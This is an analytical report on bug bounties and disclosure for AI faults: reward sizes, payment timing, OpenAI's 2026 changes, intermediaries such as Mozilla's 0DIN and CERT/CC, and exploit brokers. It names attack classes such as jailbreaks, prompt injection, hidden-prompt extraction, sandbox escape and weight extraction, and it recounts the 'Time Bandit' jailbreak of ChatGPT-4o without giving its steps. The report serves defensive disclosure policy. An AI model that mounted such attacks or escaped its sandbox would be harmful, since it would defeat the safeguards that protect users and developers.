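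All of these estimates predate the wide use of AI tools for finding bugs. These tools shorten searches, which could make finders more responsive to rewards by letting them switch targets quickly. They could also make rewards less important, because reports would take almost no effort to produce. Google received more bugs and more newcomers in 2025, but Wang and colleagues do not attribute this to the 2024 reward increase because AI tools, new competing programs and Google's changes of scope came at the same time. Top-tier and high-merit bugs tapered off later in 2025, possibly because finders had already reported the easier ones.

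### Have AI developers measured the effect?

Google has published the most data on this, but its figures don't isolate the effect of rewards. It announced rewards for generative AI faults in October 2023 and received over 140 reports in the next year. About one in six led a product team to mitigate a problem, a rate similar to that of Google's other programs, so the AI reports were apparently no worse than usual. Google gave no count for the year before the announcement.

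Google had paid more than $50,000 for AI faults by the end of that first year. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* reports that the total reached $890,000 by the end of 2025, including $350,000 from Google's dedicated AI program. These totals don't show how much of the increase came from more reports and how much from higher payments per report. Google was also adding AI products, which gave finders more to search.

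Google's comparison programs offer a better clue about scope. After Google added AI products to its abuse program in 2025, high-merit bugs in the comparison programs increased, and Wang and colleagues found that most of the additional bugs were in those AI products. Developers may therefore be able to get good AI reports by inviting them, without first paying more for the faults they already accept. But the products may also have attracted finders because they were new and poorly tested, and that attraction would fade.

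The jailbreak programs provide even less evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI also changed the models and the terms of entry when they raised their rewards. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* does not give the number of entrants or submissions before or after the increase. Even with those numbers, it would be hard to tell whether people entered because of the extra $25,000, the new model or the chance to apply at any time.

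OpenAI's larger increase for security faults in November 2026 could be more informative. It more than quadrupled the midpoints of the reward ranges on average, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI could compare monthly counts of valid, distinct faults in its AI products before and after the increase, using its Safety program as a control if the rewards there stay the same. It would need to separate established finders from newcomers, and to grade old and new reports by the same standard so that higher payouts don't make the later ones look better.

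## Does it matter when the reward is paid?

The timing of payment probably matters, but there appears to be no published experiment or platform data on how payment speed affects the number of reports. Wang and colleagues studied the size of Google's rewards, not their timing. The case for paying early rests mostly on arithmetic and on finders' complaints about slow programs. It is stronger for AI faults than for ordinary ones, because developers change their models so often that a fault can disappear while its finder waits for a decision.

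### Four delays

After sending a report, a finder waits for a first reply, a decision on whether the report is valid and how serious the fault is, the reward, and a fix. The reward can come before or after the fix.

A developer can be quick at one of these and slow at the rest. An automatic acknowledgment cuts the time to first reply to a few seconds but gives the finder no information about the outcome. Jukka Seppänen, who runs security at the cloud company UpCloud, said in Help Net Security's *How to get better results from bug bounty programs without wasting money* (2025) that "researcher trust lives and dies by responsiveness". He closely tracks how long his team takes to triage, validate and fix, but he did not mention the time to payment, which may be the delay finders care about most. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and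 colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with finders about what counts as a timely response. Five named the time to payout, while the first reply, the severity decision and the patch got one mention each.

HackerOne advises companies to act faster on more serious faults, and considers consistency more important than any particular speed. Its data show that top programs vary less in their response times. This doesn't show that consistency attracts reports, because those programs may also have more staff, clearer rules or higher rewards.

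### What finders say about waiting

Akgul and colleagues studied people who look for faults in ordinary software. In 2019 they asked 56 finders what affected their choice of bounty program, what they gained from bounties and what made the work difficult. The team condensed the answers into 54 factors and asked 159 finders to rate each one on a seven-point scale. Most of the 159 probably came from 586 people the team had contacted because they had a public report on HackerOne or Bugcrowd from the first half of 2020. The team also interviewed 24 people from the two surveys, for 43 minutes on average.

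The team converted the ratings into scores that predict which of two factors a finder would rate higher. If $\pi_j$ and $\pi_k$ are the scores of two factors, the chance that a finder puts $j$ above $k$ is

$$\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_j+\pi_k}$$

These are six of the 16 challenges, including the top five:

| Challenge | Score |
|---|---|
| Slow replies or none | 0.130 |
| Disappointing decisions, such as a lower reward than expected | 0.120 |
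| Unclear scope | 0.082 |
| Poor support from the bounty platform | 0.079 |
| Too many duplicates | 0.078 |
| Stress and uncertainty, including irregular income | 0.062 |

A finder has about a 63% chance of rating slow replies as a bigger problem than duplicates, but only a 52% chance of rating them as a bigger problem than disappointing decisions. Slow replies and disappointing decisions are therefore almost tied as the top problems, and both are well ahead of the rest.

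In the survey, finders rated money (0.191) above learning (0.170) and every other benefit of bounty work. When they chose between programs, the expected reward (0.120) came second to scope (0.156). Scores from different lists aren't comparable, so we can't tell from the survey how much money a finder would give up for a faster answer. Finders rated "ease of payment" the most useful feature of bounty platforms, but the interviewees who discussed it mostly meant a choice of currencies and a simple setup.

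Payment was also the most common source of uncertainty in the interviews, where nine people raised it. Five said uncertainty kept them from looking for bugs full time. Four wanted frequent updates when a payment was late, and one of them said such delays were acceptable if the updates came. Sending updates takes a developer very little work, so it is an obvious thing to try before hiring more staff.

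Bad handling may stop some people from reporting at all. Two of the 24 interviewees said they might not report a possible bug because they wanted to avoid an argument about scope, and a third said that exploiting bugs becomes more attractive after frustrating experiences with programs. Three people are too few to estimate how common this is.

The sample probably makes slow programs look a little better than they are, since people who had given up on bounties were unlikely to take part. Of the 159 raters, 124 were under 30, and the survey predates the chat assistants. In TechTarget's *Researchers criticize HackerOne over triage, mediation woes*, finders also complained that they regularly waited months for a response.

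### What a delay costs

Suppose that a finder reports a fault with a $10,000 reward, and has a 50% chance of acceptance and a 60% chance of being first. Leaving out the cost of writing the report, the expected reward is

$$\$10{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = \$3{,}000$$

If the money comes after six months and the finder discounts future income at 2% a month, the report is worth less today:

$$\frac{\$3{,}000}{1.02^6} \approx \$2{,}664$$

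Now ignore the discounting, and suppose instead that each month there is a 5% chance that the developer changes the model and the fault no longer reproduces. If the developer tests the report only at the end of the six months, the expected reward is

$$\$3{,}000 \times 0.95^6 \approx \$2{,}205$$

Waiting costs the finder $336 and the risk of losing eligibility costs another $795, reducing the expected reward to $1,958. A guaranteed payment would have to be delayed by more than 15 months to lose $795 in value.

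The inputs are invented, and a different finder could reasonably use others. A discount rate of 2% a month is about 27% a year, which might suit someone with irregular income or high-interest debt but is high for a salaried engineer with savings. The 5% could be far too low for a product that its developer updates every week, or too high for a fault in how an agent handles permissions, because a new model might not affect that fault.

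A model update can also cost the finder the reward without removing the fault. Suppose an update lowers the success rate of an attack on one of OpenAI's agents from 60% to 40%. The chance that the attack meets OpenAI's 50% threshold, by working in at least five of ten tries, then falls from 83% to 37%. Attackers could still use the fault, but the finder would probably not be paid.

A developer can remove this risk without paying any sooner. It can keep a copy of each recent version and test the report on the one the finder used, or it can accept a fault as eligible if it can confirm from its logs that the fault worked on the day of the report. Keeping old versions takes some storage and engineering time, and the logs may not cover everything the finder did, but both options are likely to be cheaper than raising the reward to offset the risk. With six months' delay and a 5% monthly risk, the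 developer would have to offer about $15,320 to make the report worth as much to the finder as an immediate $10,000.

Paying sooner is also fairly cheap. A company that can borrow at 5% a year loses about $241 by paying $10,000 six months early, while getting an accepted reward that much earlier is worth $1,120 to the finder in the example. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore be able to make its program more attractive by paying faster rather than paying more.

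### Paying at triage, at validation or after a fix

A developer can pay at triage (before its staff have reproduced the fault), at validation, or only after a fix, which can take far longer.

The table continues the example, with triage after two weeks, validation after two months and a fix after six months. It includes both the 2% discount and the 5% monthly risk, with the chances of acceptance and of being first held constant.

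| When the developer pays | When it settles eligibility | Expected reward, valued today |
|---|---|---|
| At triage | At triage | $2,895 |
| At validation | At validation | $2,602 |
| Half at validation, half after the fix | At validation | $2,503 |
| After the fix | At validation | $2,404 |
| After the fix | After the fix | $1,958 |

Paying at validation instead of after the fix is worth $644 to the finder if eligibility is also decided at validation. Of that, $446 comes from deciding eligibility earlier and $198 from getting the money earlier. A developer that can't change its payment schedule could therefore still give finders most of the benefit by telling them at validation that it will pay, and how much.

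Paying after a fix makes some sense for ordinary software. The developer knows more about the fault's severity by then, and the finder has a reason to stay in touch and check the repair. It works much less well for faults with no single fix, such as many jailbreaks. The developer might block the finder's exact wording within a day, add a better filter after a month, and train a more resistant model after a year. Any of these could count as the fix, so the developer effectively chooses the payment date.

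Some faults are never fixed. Piao and colleagues found two companies that exclude some AI faults because they can't patch them, and four that exclude some because the risk is low. GitHub, for instance, accepts some low risks "as a security/usability trade-off". These companies at least announce the exclusion in advance. A finder is worse off if the developer accepts the report, promises to pay after a fix and then decides not to make one. A 30% chance of that would reduce the $1,958 in the last row of the table to about $1,371.

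The finder's bargaining position also weakens once the developer has the fix. Five of Akgul and colleagues' interviewees suspected companies of tricking finders to avoid paying them. One said the company asks for more information, repairs the bug, lowers its severity rating and then stops replying. The companies might have had honest reasons, since a fault can look less serious after an engineer has studied it. But a finder can't tell from outside, and would have less reason for suspicion if the company set the reward before repairing the bug.

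Slow fixes also hurt other finders, whose duplicate reports usually go unpaid. Six interviewees linked duplicates to companies that don't patch bugs soon enough. If other people independently find the same bug once every two months, a bug that takes six months to fix will produce about three duplicates.

### The case against paying early

The main argument against fast payment is that some reports look good at triage and then fail validation. This is particularly likely with reports of AI faults. For example, a finder may honestly report that an assistant has revealed its confidential instructions when the model has made them up, and the reviewer can't tell without comparing the text with the real instructions.

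If 30% of the reports that pass triage turn out to be invalid, a developer that pays $10,000 per report at triage will spend about $14,286 for each valid one. It could try to recover the money from the finders whose reports were invalid, but that would be slow, unpopular and perhaps impossible across borders. The share of invalid reports would probably also rise, since some people would learn to write reports that pass triage without being valid. AI tools make such reports easier to write.

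Split payments limit the damage. Suppose the developer pays $2,000 at triage and $8,000 at validation. The cost per valid report is then

$$\$8{,}000 + \frac{\$2{,}000}{0.7} \approx \$10{,}857$$

or $857 more than if it paid nothing until validation. That may be reasonable for finders with a good record, but $2,000 for a plausible fake is still tempting to everyone else. For unknown finders, the developer should probably wait for validation and try to reach it sooner.

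Splitting the reward between validation and the fix seems more useful. In the table, paying half at each point gives the finder only $99 less than paying in full at validation, and the second half still gives them a reason to answer questions and test the repair. The second half needs a deadline, such as six months after validation, so that the finder gets it even if the developer never changes the system.

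When a fault's severity is uncertain, the developer could instead pay the minimum for its likely severity at validation and add the rest after further study. If the fault is eventually rated critical, the finder would receive part of the money late, but the developer would never have to ask for any of it back.

### What developers promise

Piao and colleagues found that 65% of policies that mention AI include a commitment on response times, compared with 31% of policies that don't. As with safe harbors, the gap probably reflects how detailed the policies are. The commitments range from fixed periods such as 90 days to a promise to reply "as soon as possible".

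At the 5% monthly risk in the example, about 14% of AI faults would stop reproducing within the ninety days the developer has to respond. A promise to respond also doesn't necessarily cover a decision or a payment. In its July 2024 rules on Bugcrowd, OpenAI committed to a prompt initial response, which covers only the shortest of the four delays.

Platforms could set firmer standards but have been cautious about doing so. HackerOne's *Bug Bounty Maturity Framework* describes good practice at three levels, drawing on advice from finders and customers during 2025. It is voluntary, and HackerOne does not enforce it.

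### OpenAI's revision of November 2026

OpenAI announced larger rewards for its Security program on November 2, 2026, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. Most coverage concerned the new maximum of about $172,000, but some of the other changes affect when a finder should report.

The highest base reward did not change. Exceptional findings could already earn $100,000, a limit that OpenAI had raised from $20,000 in March 2025. What OpenAI added was a set of bonuses that multiply the base. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives a multiplier of 1.30 for a fault in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. There is also a loyalty program with five tiers, and the published total implies a multiplier of 1.15 for the top one:

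$$\$100{,}000 \times 1.30 \times 1.15 \times 1.15 = \$171{,}925$$

OpenAI now pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for ordinary critical faults in ChatGPT, Codex and the API. In an OpenAI example reported by Clubic, the payment for a fault that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577. The new figure is $30,000 with the same three multipliers applied, so bonuses make up about 42% of the payment. A newcomer who reported the same fault in an older feature would presumably get $30,000, or $34,500 with a reliable demonstration.

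OpenAI offers these totals as illustrations, and typical payments have been far smaller. DIGIT's Tom Quinn reported earlier in 2026 that the program's average payout over three months was $590.95.

The loyalty bonus spreads part of the reward over time. A finder who reports a fault today may reach a higher tier and so earn more for the next one. This should help OpenAI keep people who already know its products. It does less for newcomers, who may never find a second fault, though Google's experience suggests that a few newcomers can be very productive.

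OpenAI also applied the increase to some past reports. According to Help Net Security, finders still awaiting payment get the new rates, and those paid in the previous 30 days get the difference, counting base and loyalty awards. This reduces the reward for holding back a fault, because a finder who reported in October lost little compared with one who waited until November. That reward was a problem with OpenAI's July increase in its biology program.

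The 30 days run from the payment, not the report. If two people reported faults on September 1, and OpenAI paid one on September 25 and the other on October 10, only the person who waited longer would get the extra money. Counting from the date of the report would avoid this, though any cutoff will disappoint somebody. Finders also can't be sure that OpenAI will offer extra money like this at its next increase.

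None of these changes sets a deadline for a decision or a payment. OpenAI may still get faster at both, because its engineers now use the company's models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes. Automation could also make rewards harder to win. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an automated operation that continuously finds, validates and fixes vulnerabilities, so if a finder waits to report a vulnerability, OpenAI may fix it first.

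### Short campaigns and standing offers

A developer can also choose when to offer a reward. OpenAI announced time-limited promotions with extra bonuses for particular kinds of fault in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). The first ran from March 26 to April 30, 2025, and paid $400 to $13,000 for certain access-control faults, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. Under the 2026 rules, short campaigns have their own bonus pools for people who test newly launched features.

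A campaign suits AI faults partly because the developer can leave the model unchanged for a few weeks and have enough staff ready to judge the reports, so finders face little risk of losing eligibility. A campaign can also direct attention to a new product before many people depend on it. But a deadline probably brings a rush of reports in the last few days, which slows down triage just when finders want answers. Three of the people Akgul and colleagues interviewed said time-limited events made bounty work feel more competitive.

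Campaigns can also encourage finders to keep faults secret between campaigns. In the example, a finder loses about 7% of a report's value for each month of waiting, because of discounting and the risk that the model changes. A finder who expects a campaign to double the reward can gain by holding the fault for up to nine or ten months. If there is also a 10% chance each month that somebody else reports it first, the limit falls to about four months. Attackers can exploit the fault while the finder waits, so a developer that runs campaigns should avoid a predictable schedule.

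A standing offer gives finders somewhere to send a fault on the day they find it, which is presumably one reason why OpenAI made its biology program permanent. Its weakness is that reports fall off as a program ages. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, describe a proposed auction in which the reward starts at $R_0$ and rises steadily until somebody reports a fault:

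$$R(t) = R_0 + \epsilon t$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the increase per month. It is hard to choose because the developer doesn't know how much work the search takes or how many people are competing. An increase that is too low attracts nobody, while one that is too high leads people who already have a fault to wait for a larger reward.

A developer can probably raise the reward for an AI fault faster than for an ordinary software fault without causing much delay in reporting, because the AI fault may not last. At a current reward of $10,000 and with no rivals, the finder in the example would gain by waiting another month only if the reward rose by more than about $737. With a 10% monthly chance of losing to a rival, the increase would have to exceed about $1,930. A developer could therefore add a few hundred dollars a month to a standing offer for a universal jailbreak, and anyone who found one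 would still do best to report it immediately.

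## What do intermediaries do between finder and developer?

A buyer has to see a vulnerability to judge its worth, but after seeing it no longer needs to pay for it. Economists call this problem Arrow's information paradox, after Kenneth Arrow, and it affects the sale of most kinds of information. Oyama and colleagues credit Rainer Böhme with establishing that people can trade vulnerability information, though in a market with structural failures. An intermediary can make the trade easier if both sides trust it.

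### How a trusted third party helps

Suppose a developer would pay up to $10,000 for a working universal jailbreak, but only half the people who claim to have one do. If the developer has to decide before seeing the jailbreak, it shouldn't offer more than $5,000. A finder with a real jailbreak who can get $6,000 elsewhere will turn that down, while people with worthless ones will accept. The share of real jailbreaks on offer then falls, and the developer has to lower its price again.

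Bounty programs usually avoid this by having the finder send everything before the developer decides what to pay. The developer has some reason to be honest, because finders who hear that it cheats will stop sending reports. Suppose that refusing to pay for a valid report saves the developer $10,000, but would cost it $20,000 in lost reports if other finders heard about it. Cheating is then profitable if the chance that they hear about it is below 50%. The nondisclosure agreements in private jailbreak programs probably lower that chance.

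With an intermediary, neither the finder nor the developer has to hand anything to the other first. The developer deposits the reward with the intermediary, and the finder gives the intermediary the jailbreak. The intermediary's staff try it on questions that both sides have accepted. If it works, they send the reward to the finder and the jailbreak to the developer. If it fails, the developer gets its deposit back and never sees the jailbreak. This works well for universal jailbreaks, which have a fairly clear test, but less well for faults whose severity people could dispute.

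The intermediary can also vouch for the finder. If nine in ten of the finder's earlier reports were valid, the developer in the example could offer up to $9,000 for the next one before seeing it. If the developer won't deal with the finder, the intermediary can set a date for publishing the report. A deadline doesn't get the finder paid, but it makes ignoring the report riskier for the developer.

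The finder still has to trust the intermediary, which could take the jailbreak and refuse to pay. But an established intermediary deals with many finders, so it usually has more to lose than a small developer does by cheating one of them.

### Bounty platforms

Developers pay platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd to run their bounty programs. The platform receives and triages reports, handles disputes and processes payments, as Oyama and colleagues explain. The developer chooses the scope and rewards, while the platform decides who may take part and which submissions reach the developer. Several platforms have tightened their rules for these decisions because of AI-generated reports.

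Oyama and colleagues also cite an analysis by Wachs, who treats platforms as intermediaries that make the market possible by reducing transaction costs, such as the costs of finding a partner, agreeing on terms and arranging payment. On a shared platform, someone who tests products from ten developers needs one account instead of ten separate arrangements, and each developer needs one account instead of an arrangement with every finder.

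A platform has a reason to favor the developers who pay it, and poor platform support was among the main complaints of the finders whom Akgul and colleagues surveyed. A platform also needs finders, since developers won't pay for a program that nobody joins, but this protects some finders much better than others. A small group of finders makes a large share of valid submissions, so a platform has good reason to keep them happy and little reason to side with a newcomer who has one disputed report. Developers could pay into a common fund for an independent appeals body, so that the person deciding a dispute doesn't depend on either party for future business.

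Platforms can also demand too much proof. According to Oyama and colleagues, the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, but triagers closed the reports without payment because they wanted a demonstration that would have required an actual attack. A similar problem could arise with a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon, since nobody can safely show that the instructions work.

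### Mozilla's 0DIN

Some intermediaries buy vulnerabilities with their own money. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, does this for generative AI through its 0Day Investigative Network (0DIN), which pays the finder and then notifies the developer. The security company Trend Micro has long done the same for ordinary software through its Zero Day Initiative, and it uses what it buys to protect its customers while the developer works on a fix.

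0DIN's terms of October 2, 2026 cover commonly used models and applications, both commercial and open source. A fault must be original, affect the latest generation of a model, and be neither public nor already reported. In June 2026, 0DIN's *Program Scope* named 41 models from 14 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These are the faults in models that 0DIN buys:

| Fault | Starting severity (October) | Most that severity can earn (October) | Listed price (June) |
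|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting a model's hidden prompt | Low | $500 | $100 |
| Jailbreak of a model's safeguards | Low to high | $5,000 | $500 to $1,000 |
| Escape from the restricted environment where a model runs code | Medium | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Manipulating the content a model consumes or produces | High | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Extracting a closed model's weights (its learned parameters) | Severe | $15,000 | $15,000 |

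The June list had many exceptions. It marked prompt extraction "N/A" for every model, so 0DIN apparently wasn't buying any. It also excluded jailbreaks about illicit substances for all nine Anthropic products but not for OpenAI's. For applications, 0DIN accepts only faults that start with a prompt injection and lead to an unauthorized action. Severity starts at low to medium for faults that let an attacker read data and at high to severe for those that let an attacker run commands.

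These prices matter most for jailbreaks that developers refuse to buy, where even $500 from 0DIN may be a finder's best legal offer. They matter less for a universal jailbreak on biological safety, for which OpenAI's private program pays $50,000, more than three times 0DIN's maximum for any fault.

0DIN deals with the trading problem in an unusual way, by recommending that finders first send only a high-level summary and a list of the affected models. Within three business days, its staff say whether the fault is in scope and what range of reward is likely. The finder then decides whether to send the details, which 0DIN tries to validate within two weeks. If the two sides agree on a contract, 0DIN submits payment within 30 days. The process could therefore take about seven weeks, plus the time needed to agree on the contract. The finder doesn't have to wait for a fix, which is an advantage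 when the fault may never be fixed.

The summary solves only part of the problem. 0DIN sets rewards at its discretion, and Mozilla's general terms let Mozilla use everything people submit. A finder who sends the details and then receives a low offer can refuse the contract but can't take the information back. 0DIN could fix this by making the bottom of the range binding if the fault matches the summary.

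Finders who submit duplicates are treated better than in most programs. If two people report the same fault of medium or higher severity within seven days, they split the reward, with a bonus for the better report. For a low-severity fault, the first finder gets the full reward, the second gets 50% and the third gets 20%. If the full reward is $500, a finder with a 60% chance of being first and a 40% chance of being second would earn $400 on average, compared with $300 if only the first finder were paid.

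0DIN tells the developer about a fault only after agreeing on a contract with the finder. It sends an overview, and the developer can ask for the full report. For a fault in an application, the developer gets up to 120 days to fix the problem before 0DIN publishes. If three attempts to reach the developer over two weeks fail, 0DIN publishes within 30 days.

0DIN sets no deadline for publishing faults in models. It publishes one only when it decides, in its "sole discretion", that the fault no longer materially affects mainstream models. This makes sense for jailbreaks that work on several models, because publishing after a fixed period could expose every developer that hadn't yet found a mitigation. But it also removes the pressure that a deadline would put on developers to fix the fault. Finders must stay silent until publication, so they might never get public credit for a jailbreak that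 nobody fixes. After 120 days, 0DIN could announce, without describing the method, that it had reported a fault to a named developer and the developer had not fixed it.

Finders also get less legal protection than they might expect. 0DIN can't authorize anyone to test another company's model, and the developer can still close the finder's account. Finders can stay anonymous in the published advisory, but 0DIN requires a government photo ID and a tax form before it pays them.

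### CERT/CC and the "Time Bandit" report

A public coordinator offers help instead of money. CERT/CC has coordinated vulnerability reports since it was founded in 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*, and works with everyone a fault affects. Its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* includes the general public in that group, so CERT/CC does more than represent the finder or the developer. It is also harder to accuse of favoring developers, since the ones whose faults it handles don't fund it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a US government body, sponsors CERT/CC's vulnerability notes.

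CERT/CC is most useful when direct reporting has failed. In *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, it offers help with cases that go "off the rails", such as a fault that affects several companies when only some of them reply. It accepts that finders may publish if a company stops responding, but recommends sending it a draft first. The draft gives the company a last chance to correct mistakes and shows that the finder is serious.

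CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* says that many companies are happy to receive a report even if the finder takes no further part. That should appeal to someone who found a jailbreak by accident and doesn't want months of correspondence.

David Kuszmar's experience with OpenAI shows what a coordinator can add. According to SC Media, Kuszmar found a jailbreak of ChatGPT-4o in November 2024 and tried unsuccessfully to contact OpenAI directly. heise online's *ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd and that he also approached various US authorities. Both accounts rely on the news site BleepingComputer. In July 2024, OpenAI's Bugcrowd rules directed finders with safety issues to a separate form, so OpenAI may have referred him to a program that didn't cover his jailbreak.

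Kuszmar then reported the fault, nicknamed "Time Bandit", to CERT/CC, whose staff reproduced it several times. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on December 16, 2024, and published the fault 45 days later in *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). The note credits Kuszmar and quotes an OpenAI spokesperson thanking him for disclosing his findings.

In its note, CERT/CC writes that OpenAI "has mitigated this vulnerability", but lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and says it has received no vendor statement, despite quoting the spokesperson. The status field may be out of date, but the discrepancy leaves some doubt about whether the mitigation worked. That doubt matters because the note also describes the method, which would help attackers if the mitigation were only partial. CERT/CC could avoid this problem by retesting a jailbreak just before publication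 and reporting the result.

Even so, CERT/CC got a response when the finder apparently could not on his own. OpenAI may have taken the report more seriously because it expected publication or because an established organization had reproduced the jailbreak. It might also have been working on a mitigation already. One case isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

CERT/CC now has more expertise in AI. In the summer of 2023, its parent, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, saw an urgent need for a dedicated AI response team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that this team and CERT/CC will review reports submitted through FLARE-AI, a shared reporting form, and arrange disclosure with developers when they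 think it is justified.

Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers are less aware of coordinators such as CERT/CC than software security experts are. CERT/CC's form is also longer than 0DIN's, with 13 required fields to 0DIN's nine. But CERT/CC accepts anonymous reports and 0DIN doesn't, so a finder who is afraid of losing an account may prefer CERT/CC.

Several groups want a coordinator specifically for AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* proposes an independent clearinghouse that would judge jailbreak reports, pass them to affected developers and arrange for the finder to publish after a fix. It also recommends that developers share their standards for judging severity, so that the clearinghouse and the developer could reach similar decisions.

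*Position* (2024) calls for an independent body to monitor AI security reporting and advise those affected. It lists difficult questions for such a body, including how to protect the intellectual property in models and data and how to ensure that someone takes responsibility for each fault. A body without access to a model's internals may be unable to tell whether the model's developer or the company that built a product on it should fix the fault.

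Bugcrowd supports a central coordination body, as do Cohen and Sherrets at HackerOne. Both companies might win contracts to help run one, though a free public service could also take some of their business. The proposals would be more convincing if they included a budget. A body that relied on developers for money would have the same conflict of interest as a platform.

### Exploit brokers and underground markets

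An exploit broker buys a working attack and sells it to people who want to use it, such as intelligence agencies or criminals. The broker doesn't tell the developer, because a fix would stop the attack from working for the customer who paid for it.

Brokers also run the risk that a finder could take their money and then report the fault to the developer. A broker can discourage this by paying in installments that stop when the developer fixes the fault. If a finder agrees to $60,000 over 12 equal monthly payments, they have $50,000 left to collect after two months. Even a $25,000 bounty wouldn't persuade them to report the fault at that point, unless they expected the developer to fix it soon anyway.

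Oyama and colleagues cite research in which Allodi documents underground prices for software exploits at or above the level of legitimate bounties. Prices are this high even though criminals can't take a trading partner who cheats to court, which should make their markets less efficient. Allodi also found that these markets are slow to add new exploits. Oyama and colleagues conclude that an attacker has little to gain by switching to reporting when the bounty is small.

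The listed price is a poor guide to what a finder would earn. A seller might charge $2,000 and sell five copies, or find no buyer, and could face prosecution either way. A bounty somewhat below the underground price may therefore be enough for an undecided finder, but probably not for someone who is already a successful criminal.

Allodi's prices are for software exploits, and jailbreaks may be worth less. The buyer usually has to use the jailbreak through an account that the developer can monitor and close, and the next model update may stop it from working. People also post many jailbreaks for free. A universal jailbreak that few people know about could still be valuable, and Anthropic takes this possibility seriously enough to pay firms to watch black markets.

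### When a market does worse than a public coordinator

Oyama and colleagues cite Kannan and Telang, who show in a 2005 model that an unregulated market for vulnerabilities can be worse for the public than coordinated disclosure, in which the coordinator pays finders nothing, even though paying them should bring in more reports. In the model, a commercial intermediary buys vulnerabilities and shares them with its subscribers, who can then protect themselves. The intermediary has a reason to let the information leak, because attacks on non-subscribers make a subscription more valuable.

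A simple example shows how few leaks it takes to cancel the benefit. Suppose a public coordinator would hear about 10 faults a year and a commercial buyer would hear about 15. Developers fix every reported fault before attackers use it, unless the information leaks. Attackers have a 10% chance of finding an unreported fault by themselves, but are certain to use a leaked one. The buyer's five extra reports prevent an average of 0.5 attacks a year. If the buyer leaks a share $\ell$ of its 15 faults and the coordinator leaks none, the buyer does more good only if

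$$15\,\ell < 5 \times 0.1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \ell < 3.3\%$$

If the buyer leaked one fault in 30, that would cancel the benefit of receiving 50% more reports. The result depends heavily on how likely attackers are to find a fault without help. If that chance were 50% instead of 10%, the buyer could leak one fault in six before it did worse than the coordinator.

Kannan and Telang found that a publicly funded coordinator that pays finders does better than even a regulated market. It would attract the extra reports and have no motive to leak them. The main drawback is that taxpayers would pay to find faults in the products of very rich companies. A government could recover the cost by charging developers a fee, as long as the fee didn't depend on how the coordinator judged individual reports.

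Unlike the intermediary in the model, 0DIN commits to contacting the developer after each purchase. But Mozilla also promotes a dashboard for scanning AI models and tracking their vulnerabilities. A jailbreak that still works is more useful for such a scanner than one that developers have blocked, so Mozilla could gain from a slow fix even if nothing leaks. 0DIN's terms set no deadline for contacting the developer after the contract is signed. 0DIN could address this concern by including in each advisory the dates it signed the contract and notified the developer.

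### Delay and leaks

The developer usually hears about a fault later when the finder goes through an intermediary. With 0DIN, the summary and validation can take about two and a half weeks, and the contract takes further time. If there is a 10% chance each month that an attacker finds the same fault, a 17-day delay adds about a 6% chance that an attacker finds it before the developer hears of it. This added risk matters if the finder would otherwise have told the developer on the first day, but it is small compared with the risk from a finder who tells nobody.

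0DIN could warn the developer during validation, but even a vague warning might help the developer's engineers find the fault themselves and fix it before 0DIN has agreed to pay the finder. The developer could solve this by promising in advance to treat any fault that the warning helps it find as the finder's discovery.

Every additional organization that knows about a fault could leak it. If each one has a 1% chance of leaking it before the fix, adding an intermediary to the finder and the developer raises the total risk from about 2% to 3%. The bigger danger is that someone could steal many faults at once. A break-in at 0DIN could expose faults in the products of more than a dozen developers, instead of just one. An intermediary can limit the damage by deleting the details once the developer has them, but then it couldn't check the fix or use the fault in a scanner.

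### Do intermediaries bring in additional reports?

The number of reports an intermediary receives doesn't show how many would have failed to reach the developer without it. If 100 people report faults through a platform and 80 of them would otherwise have written to the developer, the platform has added only 20 reports. CERT/CC's note and 0DIN's terms don't give the figures needed for this calculation.

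Kuszmar's report probably reached OpenAI only because of CERT/CC, since he had already tried to reach the company himself. But without CERT/CC he might have published the jailbreak, and OpenAI would then have learned about it at the same time as everyone else. An intermediary can therefore be valuable even if it doesn't increase the number of faults developers eventually hear about.

Intermediaries probably increase reporting most for companies that have no reporting channel of their own. But some finders don't report vulnerabilities in those companies' systems because they fear liability, and an intermediary can't promise that the company won't sue. Anonymous reporting through CERT/CC might help some of these finders more than a payment from 0DIN would.

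For developers that already have a reporting channel, the additional reports an intermediary brings are more likely to be about faults they refuse to pay for, such as jailbreaks. 0DIN adds new models to its list from time to time, so a developer could compare how many valid reports it receives before and after 0DIN lists one of its models. It would have to count both direct reports and those from 0DIN, because a finder who switches from one route to the other doesn't add a report.

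## How does one report reach every developer it concerns?

A report usually reaches only the developers the finder sends it to. That is enough for a fault in one company's login page, but not for a transferable flaw, such as a jailbreak that works on four companies' assistants. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, says that someone who spots a problem in one system isn't usually checking whether other vendors share it.

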